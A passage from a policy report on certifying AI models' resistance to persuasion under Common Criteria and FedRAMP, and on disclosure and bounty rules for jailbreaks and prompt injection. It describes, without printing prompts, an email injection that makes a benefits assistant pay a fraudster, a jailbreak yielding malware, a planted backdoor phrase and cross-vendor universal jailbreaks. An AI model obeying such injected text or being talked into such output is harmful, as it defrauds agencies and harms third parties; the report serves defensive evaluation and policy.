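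The certificate also covers only one version of the product, in one configuration. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro explain in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that certificates typically last five years, but any change to the product, even a security patch, formally affects their validity. This suits a passport chip much better than a hosted model. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 about three weeks after releasing it, so a certificate for the June version would not have covered the July version without further review.

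The European Union's own certification scheme, EUCC, is voluntary and uses Common Criteria. Viou (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal that would speed up European certification and let companies use it to simplify compliance with other rules. If that happens, gaps in what certificates cover will matter more.

### Looking for weaknesses

Vulnerability analysis is the part of an evaluation most relevant to persuasion. Under Common Criteria (2022), evaluators study the vendor's documents and search public sources for possible weaknesses, then attack the product to see which ones they can exploit. The vendor chooses one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the level determines how strong an attacker the product must resist. EAL2 normally includes the second level, EAL4 the third and EAL5 the fourth, but a vendor can choose a higher one.

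The method's list of attacks includes one close to case C, in which an outsider's email gets the benefits assistant to send him money. Evaluators should consider whether an attacker could "deceive a trusted process" into changing a protected file that it would not normally touch. The list also includes SQL injection as an example of badly formatted input that the product should reject. A fraudulent email is harder to catch by checking its format, because the format is normal.

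The advice on backdoors would help less with case A, where an insider has planted a secret phrase in the model. The advice is to run every documented function and inspect any code that never ran. A backdoor in a model's weights is not a separate piece of code, so this search would probably miss it.

The method's "misuse" category covers customers who accidentally configure a product insecurely, often because the instructions are poor. It does not cover Case D, in which a caseworker deliberately talks the assistant into writing malware. An evaluator could treat his jailbreak as an attempt to bypass a security function, but only if the security target listed refusing such requests among the product's security functions.

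### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria evaluators measure the difficulty of an attack by its "attack potential". They add points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack requires. In the 2022 edition, a total of up to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

The table below scores four ways of persuading a model. It assumes that the attacker uses only public information and can query the model freely without risk of detection, so knowledge and access add nothing to the scores.

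| | Novice, one day | Expert, seven hours | Expert, three months | Expert, three months, with specialised software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Rating | Basic | Basic | Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN levels it defeats | All five | All five | 4 and 5 | 5 only |

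The novice's bypass would prevent a certificate at every level. The expert's three-month attack would prevent one only at the fourth or fifth level. If the expert needed more than six months, the total would be 25 and the attack would not prevent a certificate at any level.

UK AISI's experts broke one system in ten minutes and a better defended one in just over seven hours, but both times score zero points because the shortest period in the table is one day. Even if the experts had needed confidential information from the developer, which adds three points, the total would have been 9. The second system, despite being much more resistant to jailbreaks, would therefore fail at the lowest level if its security target claimed to resist universal jailbreaks.

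If an attack is too hard for the chosen level, evaluators record a residual vulnerability, and the laboratory can still pass the product. Malacario and colleagues explain that EUCC's "substantial" certificates cover the first two AVA_VAN levels and its "high" certificates cover the other three. The three-month attack would therefore not stop a model from getting a "high" certificate at level three, so a buyer should check the AVA_VAN level as well as the label.

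### Where the scale fits models badly

The access score could change the result. An attack that needs at least a month of access can earn ten points if the attacker risks detection throughout. If the developer of a hosted model watched for suspicious accounts and closed them, the three-month attack might score 26, which is Beyond High, instead of 16. But monitoring is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can easily open new accounts, and no obstacle to one who practises on a downloaded copy. An evaluator would have to judge how well the monitoring worked before giving the developer credit for it.

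Time is also hard to count when many people attack at once. Fifty experts who each work a 40-hour week put in 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If the evaluator counts one week, time earns one point and the attack scores 7. If the evaluator counts the total labour, time earns 19 points and the attack scores 25. The method refers to "the total amount of time taken by an attacker" and allows an attacker to be several people, so it is unclear which count applies. Automated attacks make time even harder to count, because software can do months of human trial and error overnight.

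The score can also fall sharply after certification. Once an expert publishes a jailbreak that took three months to find, a novice can copy it in minutes, and the score falls from 16 to 0. Ordinary software has the same problem, but its vendor can usually patch the flaw. EUCC expects certificate holders to assess each newly discovered vulnerability that may apply to their product, which would be expensive for a developer that received several jailbreak reports a week.

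Attack potential also leaves out how much damage an attack does. Malacario and colleagues note that Common Criteria assumes the worst impact in every case. A jailbreak that produces insults therefore scores the same as an equally difficult one that produces a pathogen recipe. Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, depends heavily on what the attacker gains. A buyer needs to know about both difficulty and damage. Hub France IA (2026) includes both in its criteria for attacks on AI systems, with one indicator for impact and another for technical ease, which covers time, expertise, knowledge and access.

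These problems may all be fixable. The method's numbers are, by its own description, "not mathematically proven," and certification authorities may adjust them for particular technologies. Smart card evaluators already use their own version. A version for AI models could distinguish minutes from hours and state how to count parallel or automated attacks.

### Can a refusal be a testable security function?

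A vendor that wanted credit for its model's refusals might write in its security target that the model "refuses harmful requests". An evaluator should reject this wording, because the evaluation method calls for a fail verdict when a description in ordinary language leaves technical terms undefined or causes confusion through ambiguity. "Harmful" is undefined, and defining it by the user's purpose would not help much, because a model often cannot verify that purpose.

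The vendor could instead define the prohibited output, as in "The assistant does not supply program code to caseworkers." That is much easier to test, and nobody has to guess why the caseworker wanted the code. This works for a housing benefit assistant but not for a general model sold to programmers. The developer of such a model could list specific prohibited outputs and have trained reviewers apply a written guide, but borderline cases would remain.

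Language models are also hard to certify because their answers vary. At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in October 2026, a talk on certifying language models argued that Common Criteria is rooted in determinism, meaning that the same input should produce the same predictable output. According to ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), language models break this assumption, which makes the traditional methods difficult or even impossible to apply. An international quality standard for AI, quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, similarly states that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

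But Common Criteria allows security mechanisms that can fail by chance. Its evaluation method shows how to calculate that risk with the example of a PIN, which an attacker can always guess by luck. After the system bans repeated digits and simple sequences, 5,026 four-digit PINs remain. A lockout rule limits the attacker to an average of one guess a minute, so he will need about 2,513 minutes, or 42 hours. Because a layman could do this within days, the attack scores 1, which is too low for any certificate.

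An evaluator could similarly test how often a model fails. The vendor would claim that the model complies in no more than a stated share of attempts when tested with a stated set of attacks, rather than that it always refuses. This also addresses the rule that another evaluator should be able to repeat a test and get the same overall result, since the second evaluator would only need to find a similar rate, not identical answers.

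The comparison with a PIN fails when an attacker can invent new wording. The evaluator knows how many PINs are possible, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them. But nobody knows how many wordings would persuade a model, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. A model's failure rate on known attacks can be tested, but unlike the PIN calculation, it does not bound an attacker's chances of success.

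### Certifying the software around the model

The ICCC talk proposed a way to certify products now that avoids these difficulties. The vendor would isolate the language model, treat it as a component that performs no security function, and put a "mediator" of ordinary, predictable software between it and anything important. Evaluators would then attack the mediator. The target was EAL2, a fairly modest assurance level.

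In case C, the mediator could require a caseworker to approve every new account. The evaluator could then assume that every fraudulent email will persuade the model, and check whether the money is still safe. That check is more useful to a buyer worried about fraud than a test of the model.

The drawback is that the certificate would not cover the model's refusals. It would help little with case D unless the mediator also blocked program code. A general chatbot whose only protection against misuse is its own refusals and classifiers could not be certified, because the proposal leaves those safeguards outside the evaluation.

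Common Criteria also has rules for products assembled from separately evaluated parts, which suit an integrator that builds an assistant on a developer's model. The evaluator must check whether weaknesses left over from the first evaluation have become exploitable in the combined product. For example, a laboratory might certify a model that sometimes treats false emails as true, on the assumption that it would only write summaries. If the integrator then connects the model to a payment system, that assumption no longer holds, and the evaluator has to consider the weakness again. These rules would divide responsibility sensibly between the two firms if models were certified in the first place.

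### Work under way on AI

No protection profile for general-purpose AI models appears to have been published yet, but several groups are working on related projects. ISO, the international standards body, lists a project, ISO/IEC 26160, that would add notes on AI for evaluators and consider a new class of AI security functions. This could eventually give vendors an accepted way to make claims about refusals. The project is at an early stage; it was a proposal in November 2025, and a working group has since prepared a draft.

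A French testing laboratory has developed a modular protection profile for machine learning systems in general. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts it with existing approaches that focus on exploiting the model itself. The new profile applies traditional penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. It may therefore measure a model's resistance to tampering better than its resistance to persuasion.

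The conference programme from ICCC (2026) includes a proposal by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, for evaluating products that integrate AI, and a talk by Malacario on rethinking certification for AI. A method developed elsewhere would not automatically apply under EUCC. The EUCC rules, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), refer to the 2022 editions of the criteria and the method, although ISO (2026) published a new edition of the method in May.

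### What FedRAMP approves

FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal agencies, and each agency then decides whether to use them. The provider first sets a boundary around the service. Everything inside it is subject to assessment, including staff, procedures and software. FedRAMP (2026) calls anything not entirely inside this boundary a third-party information resource. If the integrator sought approval for the benefits assistant, the rented model could be such a resource, and the agency would need to find out whether anyone had assessed it.

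Under FedRAMP's traditional route, Rev5, the provider documents how it meets security controls drawn from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and an independent assessor checks those controls. There are more controls in the Moderate baseline than in the Low, and more again in the High, because a failure could do more damage at each level. The newer route, 20x, relies more on measured outcomes and less on written plans. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026* reports that in June 2026 FedRAMP made 20x widely available and began to replace the three impact levels with certification classes. The classes run from A, which offers minimal assurance, to D.

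After approval, providers must keep looking for weaknesses and report to their customers. FedRAMP is moving from monthly submissions to shared reports every three months. It also handles changes more flexibly than Common Criteria does. A routine change, such as one that reduces a known vulnerability, needs less scrutiny than a "transformative" one that brings substantial new risks. A developer could probably update a classifier to block a new jailbreak as a routine change, but replacing the whole model would be more likely to need an in-depth assessment.

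### Claude's High authorisation

In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Department of War authorised Claude for FedRAMP High workloads. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this authorisation, together with two Defense Department levels granted at the same time, the highest cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. A buyer could easily conclude from this that Claude had passed a demanding test of resistance to manipulation.

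There is no public evidence that Claude's FedRAMP assessment included tests for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The current revision of NIST's control catalogue dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and none of its controls specifies such tests, though some are broad enough to allow them. The High baseline includes penetration testing and input validation, so an assessor could have sent Claude hostile prompts. But an assessor could also have satisfied these controls by attacking the servers and login system and checking that forms rejected malformed data.

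FedRAMP's new rules, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), acknowledge in a note that past guidance on scanning and monitoring generally focused on "CVE-type vulnerabilities" and did not address other types. Developers rarely assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks. A FedRAMP authorisation is good evidence that an assessor examined how the service protected government data, but it does not show how easily a user could persuade the model.

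### How FedRAMP times repairs

FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules could cover persuasion much better. They become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP takes its definition of "vulnerability" from section 650 of the U.S. Code. Prompt injection usually meets that definition, but whether jailbreaks do is disputed. FedRAMP adds that the term includes all "potential weaknesses in protection", intentional or not, which gives an assessor some support for counting both as vulnerabilities.

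Providers must find, track and respond to vulnerabilities. How fast they should act depends on the class of certification, the possible impact on agencies, whether an attack could come from the internet, and whether someone is likely to exploit the vulnerability. The table gives the recommended times, counted from the provider's evaluation, for a vulnerability that is reachable from the internet and likely exploitable. Level 5 is the most serious.

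| Impact on agencies | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Level 4 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Level 3 | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| Level 2 | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

Providers "should" meet these times, but they are not absolute deadlines, and a provider can meet them without eliminating the weakness. FedRAMP distinguishes remediation, which removes a vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its likelihood or impact. If a full repair is impossible, the provider should keep making partial improvements. This approach suits persuadability well, because developers can reduce it but not eliminate it.

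In case C, the assistant counts as reachable from the internet even if it has no direct connection, because the rules cover systems that act on outside material such as the fraudster's email. If the integrator held a Class C certification and rated the impact at level 4, it should act within four days. Requiring a caseworker to approve every new account could reduce the likelihood of theft to almost nothing. FedRAMP would then call the vulnerability "fully mitigated", even though the model would still treat the email as genuine.

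The rules fit case D less well. FedRAMP counts a vulnerability as likely exploitable only if the adverse effect would occur "within the cloud service offering", and it measures impact by the effect on agencies that use the service. The caseworker's malware wrecks the computer of someone who is not a customer. Even an integrator that treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability could therefore give it a low priority. At Class C, the target for a level 4 weakness is four days if it is likely exploitable and 64 days if it is not.

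The provider makes many of these judgments itself, although FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires it to consider the context of its service. It can also record an "accepted vulnerability" that it does not intend to fix. That is more honest than pretending a model is immune, but an agency would have to read the record to know what risk it was taking. The rules also set no minimum resistance to persuasion, so a provider could respond promptly to every report and still run a model that is easy to persuade.

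### Do the newer AI standards test resistance?

NIST is writing "control overlays" for AI, which select and adapt controls from its catalogue for particular uses, such as chat assistants and agents. Because FedRAMP draws on the same catalogue, the overlays could give its assessors a more direct reason to test models. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which arranges security goals under NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework so that an organisation can decide which to work on first. The European standards institute ETSI has a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, which requires developers to test models and systems before release.

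Other standards advise on threats or testing. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange's contributions to prEN 18282 and to ISO/IEC 27090, which concerns AI security. It also refers auditors to OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a three-level checklist. An ISO technical specification (2025) helps testers choose methods based on an AI system's risks.

| Standard | What it asks for | Does it grade resistance to persuasion? |
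|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Security controls adapted to particular uses of AI | No; mainly controls and processes |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Priorities for managing AI-related security risks | No; a process |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices, including testing before release | No; it requires a test but sets no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems | No; guidance |
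| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | A risk-based choice of tests | No; it helps to design a test |
| OWASP verification standard | Checks at three levels of rigour | Partly; it verifies safeguards, but its levels do not measure an attacker's effort |
| ISO/IEC 26160 (early draft) | AI additions to Common Criteria | Possibly, if it defines refusals as a security function |

Process requirements are still worth having, because a company that has to test its model may put more work into defending it. But a developer can follow a good process and still sell a weak model, for example by testing carefully and then accepting a high failure rate. An agency that wants to know how hard its assistant is to persuade needs the test results as well as the certificate.

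### Would a certificate mislead buyers?

Critics of certifying a model's resistance to persuasion can argue that buyers would trust the certificate too much. Few procurement officers read the security target, which defines what was evaluated, and "certified" sounds like a judgment of the whole product. The result could also be out of date before the buyer signs the contract. OWASP AI Exchange warns that evaluation "does not prove correctness" and that results depend on the model version, configuration, threats and operating context. If any of these changes, a model that resisted persuasion in the laboratory might fail once the agency starts using it.

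Certification has never guaranteed immunity to attack. A bank vault's rating measures how long it resists certain tools, and attack potential similarly measures the effort needed to break a computer product. A laboratory could report that experts with public information and ordinary equipment spent two months trying to make the assistant pay an unapproved account and failed. On the official scale, that effort scores 13 points and would support a claim at AVA_VAN.3. Buyers can use this result to compare products, although it does not rule out a cleverer attack.

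Graded claims are the better answer for an assistant whose payments pass through ordinary software, and a laboratory could certify such an assistant today. They are less convincing for a general model's refusals. If an expert can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, the model cannot qualify for even the lowest grade of resistance to one. Its developer would have good reason to leave refusals out of the security target and obtain a certificate covering only logins and encryption. The certificate would be accurate, but buyers might well assume it covered the model's behaviour too.

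A protection profile could prevent this by requiring the vendor of every AI product of a given type to make some claim about hostile text, however modest. It could also require the vendor to state on the certificate's first page whether the laboratory tested the model's refusals. Until such a profile exists, the benefits agency should ask for the security target before giving a supplier credit for a certificate, and should run its own acceptance test on the assistant it will use.

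## Reporting a way to persuade a model: disclosure rules and practice

Publishing a jailbreak can make a hard attack easy, so how long a certificate or an acceptance test stays useful depends partly on what finders do with the jailbreaks they discover. For ordinary bugs, researchers customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after the vendor has repaired the product. Many developers run reporting programmes that work this way but exclude jailbreaks. Since September 2026, European law has also required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities within 24 hours.

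### What coordinated disclosure assumes

In case B, a researcher who found the bug in the attachment code would report it to the integrator, which would fix it and send the agency an update. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the vendor has done nothing. Anthropic uses such deadlines when Claude finds flaws in other companies' software. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

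This works because the finder can identify a responsible vendor, the vendor can fix the bug, and publication poses little risk to customers who install the fix. A jailbreak like the one in case D often meets none of these conditions. The caseworker's wording got past the developer's refusals, but the integrator could have blocked program code, so either firm might tell the finder to contact the other. The same wording may also work on rival models. The finder would have to test them all to know whom to warn, and every company she warned could leak the method. If eight companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34 percent.

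A developer can block a reported technique, as Anthropic did with the one Amazon found, but an attacker may then reword it. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Publishing a technique after blocking it therefore gives attackers wording they can adapt. The original wording may also still work on other companies' models and on downloaded copies that nobody has updated.

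Prompt injection fits the custom better when the integrator can change the application. In case C, once the integrator requires a telephone call before any payment to a new account, publishing the fraudster's email poses little risk to the agency. Agencies that bought similar assistants from other suppliers would still be exposed until those suppliers added a check.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on many services

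In 2025, the coordination centre CERT/CC tried to handle two jailbreaks in the usual way, one reported by David Kuzsmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight services affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven of the same eight for Liddle's. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them.

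CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. OpenAI, one of the first five, had 50 days' notice, and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not show whether or when Microsoft received a warning.

Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the note. DeepSeek said that its model had hallucinated, or made up, the system prompt and "internal parameters" it had seemed to reveal. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although DeepSeek accepted in its reply that a jailbreak had occurred.

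DeepSeek had a point about the supposed leak, since invented parameters are not a company secret. Its broader distinction is less convincing, because when almost the same wording works against eight services from competing companies, the likely cause is something the models share, such as how developers train them to refuse. That looks more like a problem of architecture than a mistake by one company. A shared cause also explains why DeepSeek could not offer a corrected version with a release date, the usual response to a bug report.

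The note was not much help to customers either. According to CERT/CC, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the entries for the other six companies record no statement, and the note does not identify who changed what. A ChatGPT customer who read VU#667211 would have had to try the jailbreak to see whether it still worked, whereas a GitLab customer could check a version number to see whether a flaw was gone. Coordination did get a warning to seven competitors, which a single researcher might have found difficult. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk.

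### How many vendors accept jailbreak reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists that the research firm Gartner compiles for buyers, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard file where websites list security contacts. They found a policy or contact point for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36 percent of the sample, had no public channel for reporting flaws in their products.

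Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten (71 percent) accepted reports of it. Of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks, three (27 percent) accepted reports of them. These rates cover only the few vendors that took a position. Across the whole sample, only about 1 percent expressly accepted jailbreak reports.

A company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still act on them, however. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy, yet it had patched a flaw that let planted text run code on a user's computer. The study also had no access to private programmes, and its data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Google opened new programmes.

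Vendors were much more willing to accept flaws described by their consequences. When a policy mentioned harms such as unauthorised actions or access to another customer's data, the vendor accepted them 91 percent of the time. Someone who found the weakness in case C would therefore do better to report that a stranger can make the assistant pay an unapproved account than to report "a prompt injection". Whoever found the jailbreak in case D can't describe it this way, because the person harmed is outside the vendor's systems.

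Among the vendors that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Lack of impact is a fair reason when a user talks a chatbot into being rude, but not when the user gets it to write working malware. Poor reproducibility is a weak reason, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Two vendors said they could not patch such flaws directly. That may justify not paying for a report, but the company can still learn from it.

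### What four large developers pay for

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers planted text that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes dangerous attacks. If an email hijacked the benefits assistant one time in ten, and attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent it 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of at least one payment. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if it can take "discrete remediation steps", so flaws that are harder to repair are less likely to qualify.

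OpenAI's ordinary security programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company buys some of them privately. In July it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the ordinary programme, the top reward for an exceptional finding is $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

Anthropic makes a similar division. The May 2026 terms of its public bounty on HackerOne cover infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks, though the company accepts reports of them by email. It has paid for jailbreaks in separate programmes. One, announced in 2025, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers Anthropic had not yet released. In an earlier week-long challenge, 339 researchers held more than 300,000 conversations with a test version of Claude, and four teams shared $55,000,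 according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also accepted reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks because Google considers them content problems. But according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, qualifying bugs include planted prompts that unlock a victim's front door or send her email to an attacker. The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim rather than for the injection itself. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain this distinction by saying that a security flaw "requires a fix", whereas a risk of abuse is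 often part of a useful feature, so the company tries to limit its exploitation at scale.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, but not for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft gives its highest severity rating to an injection that takes privileged actions on another user's behalf without that user clicking anything, as in case C. Even so, the maximum listed award for this type of flaw is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for conventional code injection. Microsoft handles harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. One of its content categories is output that makes unlawful activity much easier, so Microsoft might investigate a jailbreak like case D even though the bounty would not pay for it.

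| Company | Pays for | Excludes from its public bounty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reliable hijacking of a victim's agent; universal biology jailbreaks, in a private programme | Jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code; some jailbreaks, in separate programmes | Jailbreaks and harmful output |
| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
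| Microsoft | Prompt injection that harms another user | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; harmful content |

These exclusions can leave a researcher with no programme that will pay for a report. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose public programme excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use.

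The companies also differ over secrecy. OpenAI's biology programme requires a signed agreement. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets itself no deadline for giving permission, although it sets one for other companies. Its terms do let researchers report similar flaws to other vendors, which is essential when a jailbreak works on several models. Microsoft's bounty incorporates its coordinated disclosure terms. Google sends jailbreak reports to feedback tools inside its products, where the finder probably has no one to agree a publication date with.

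### Is a working jailbreak an actively exploited vulnerability?

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) observe in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosure of flaws used to be mainly voluntary. This changed on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, took effect. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

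The duties also cover products sold before the Act's main requirements take effect in December 2027, as Jones Day (2026) notes. A manufacturer does not have to search its old products for flaws, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. If the benefits agency told the integrator about the theft in case C at nine on Monday morning, the early warning would be due by nine on Tuesday and the full notification by nine on Thursday.

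Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. This definition gives uneven results when applied to persuasion.

| Event | Malicious actor? | Without the owner's permission? | Must the manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher jailbreaks a model to test it | No | Depends on the terms | No |
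| A fraudster's email obtains a payment (case C) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A caseworker obtains malware (case D) | Yes | Yes, unless the agency allowed it | Only if the jailbreak exploits a "vulnerability" |
| A criminal jailbreaks a downloaded model on his own computer | Yes | No, because he owns the system | Probably not |

These answers assume that the Act covers the product, which is uncertain for a model that customers reach only through a website. The Act's recitals confirm the first answer by exempting flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. A jailbreak is therefore reportable only if the manufacturer has reliable evidence that somebody used it maliciously.

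A developer that monitors its users will often have such evidence, so it matters what counts as a single vulnerability. If every successful wording counts separately, a large developer might have to send several warnings a day. One report would be enough if the vulnerability is the model's general openness to persuasion, but the authorities would learn nothing new from it. A sensible compromise would be to report a technique once, when it is new and criminals have used it to cause real harm. The Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026.

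From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and report flaws they find in a component to its maker. If these duties apply to AI products, they should reduce the share of vendors with no reporting channel from 36 percent and help reports get from integrators to developers. They will not require companies to pay for reports of jailbreaks.

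### The American clearinghouse

The United States has no equivalent duty for developers in general. According to Alston & Bird, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which the Treasury Secretary leads in voluntary collaboration with industry. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the clearinghouse's work as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, confirming the vulnerabilities, and organising repairs and patch distribution.

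The order is mainly a response to models that find flaws in other software, so a persuadable model fits the clearinghouse poorly. Nobody can scan a model for every wording that might persuade it, or distribute a patch that blocks them all. The clearinghouse could still deal with the results of a jailbreak, for example if criminals talked a model into finding flaws in hospital software.

Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. Other developers could make the same promises, but the order does not require them to. Anthropic's promise does not define "significant", so the company decides which jailbreaks officials hear about, unless someone else tells them first, as Amazon did.

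### The researcher's legal risk

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer crime law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access, and companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to see. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to give her a poison recipe through her own account has probably not entered a closed part of a computer, but she may have done so if she plants text that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files.

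Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it covers only testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Whether a jailbreak counts as one is as unclear here as it is in procurement and liability law, and a researcher who studies jailbreaks could be prosecuted if it does not.

Copyright law poses a smaller risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The prohibition fits most jailbreaks poorly, because a refusal usually limits what a model will write rather than access to a protected work. Security research has an exemption, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend another for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. It found that the obstacles researchers described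 came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption would not remove.

A company can reduce these risks by promising not to take legal action, which is known as a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not. Anthropic's applies if the company, in its "sole determination", considers the research to be in good faith and within its policy. That policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a cautious researcher could not be sure that the promise covers jailbreak research. The promise also binds only Anthropic, so if she tested the benefits assistant by sending the agency false claims, the agency could still report her to the police.

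Longpre and colleagues propose broader protection in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want developers to protect researchers who follow agreed rules and to accept reports of any "flaw", a term that covers violations of safety policies as well as security policies. Reports would use a standard form that lists the system tested, what it did and which policy that broke. A shared hub would then send each report to every developer whose model might be affected.

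The proposal would solve several of the problems in case D. The finder would not have to prove that the jailbreak was a vulnerability, decide whether to report it to the integrator or the developer, or test eight rival models. CERT/CC did part of the hub's job in 2025, but without a common form or any assurance that the companies would respond.

The obvious drawback is that if every unwanted answer counts as a flaw, staff will have to sort through thousands of reports of rude remarks to find those about malware. Anthropic already closes theoretical and AI-written reports that arrive without a working demonstration. A hub could apply a similar rule and use a severity scale to decide what to read first. Developers may also worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can exclude them by requiring prompt reporting and forbidding harm to others.

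### Publication or secrecy

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs, because publication gives attackers text they can use and the developer may never have a complete fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a lower discoverability score to a technique that stays confidential. Private records carry their own risk, however. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the European reporting platform will hold a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. The delegated act lets authorities delay passing reports on.

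But secrecy leaves buyers unprotected. An agency is less likely to add a telephone check against a fraud it has never heard of, and a developer is less likely to strengthen a model against a technique that only its competitor knows. Secrecy also removes a vendor's main reason to fix the flaw quickly. The discoverability score makes this worse, because a developer can lower a jailbreak's rating by keeping the finder quiet, without making the model harder to persuade.

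Finders can name the affected products, describe the harm, give the success rate and explain how customers can protect themselves, while withholding the exact wording of the prompt. CERT/CC came close to this in VU#667211, which describes two jailbreaks in general terms but does not print the full prompts. Readers cannot check a claim reported this way, but a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI could test the prompt privately and confirm the result.

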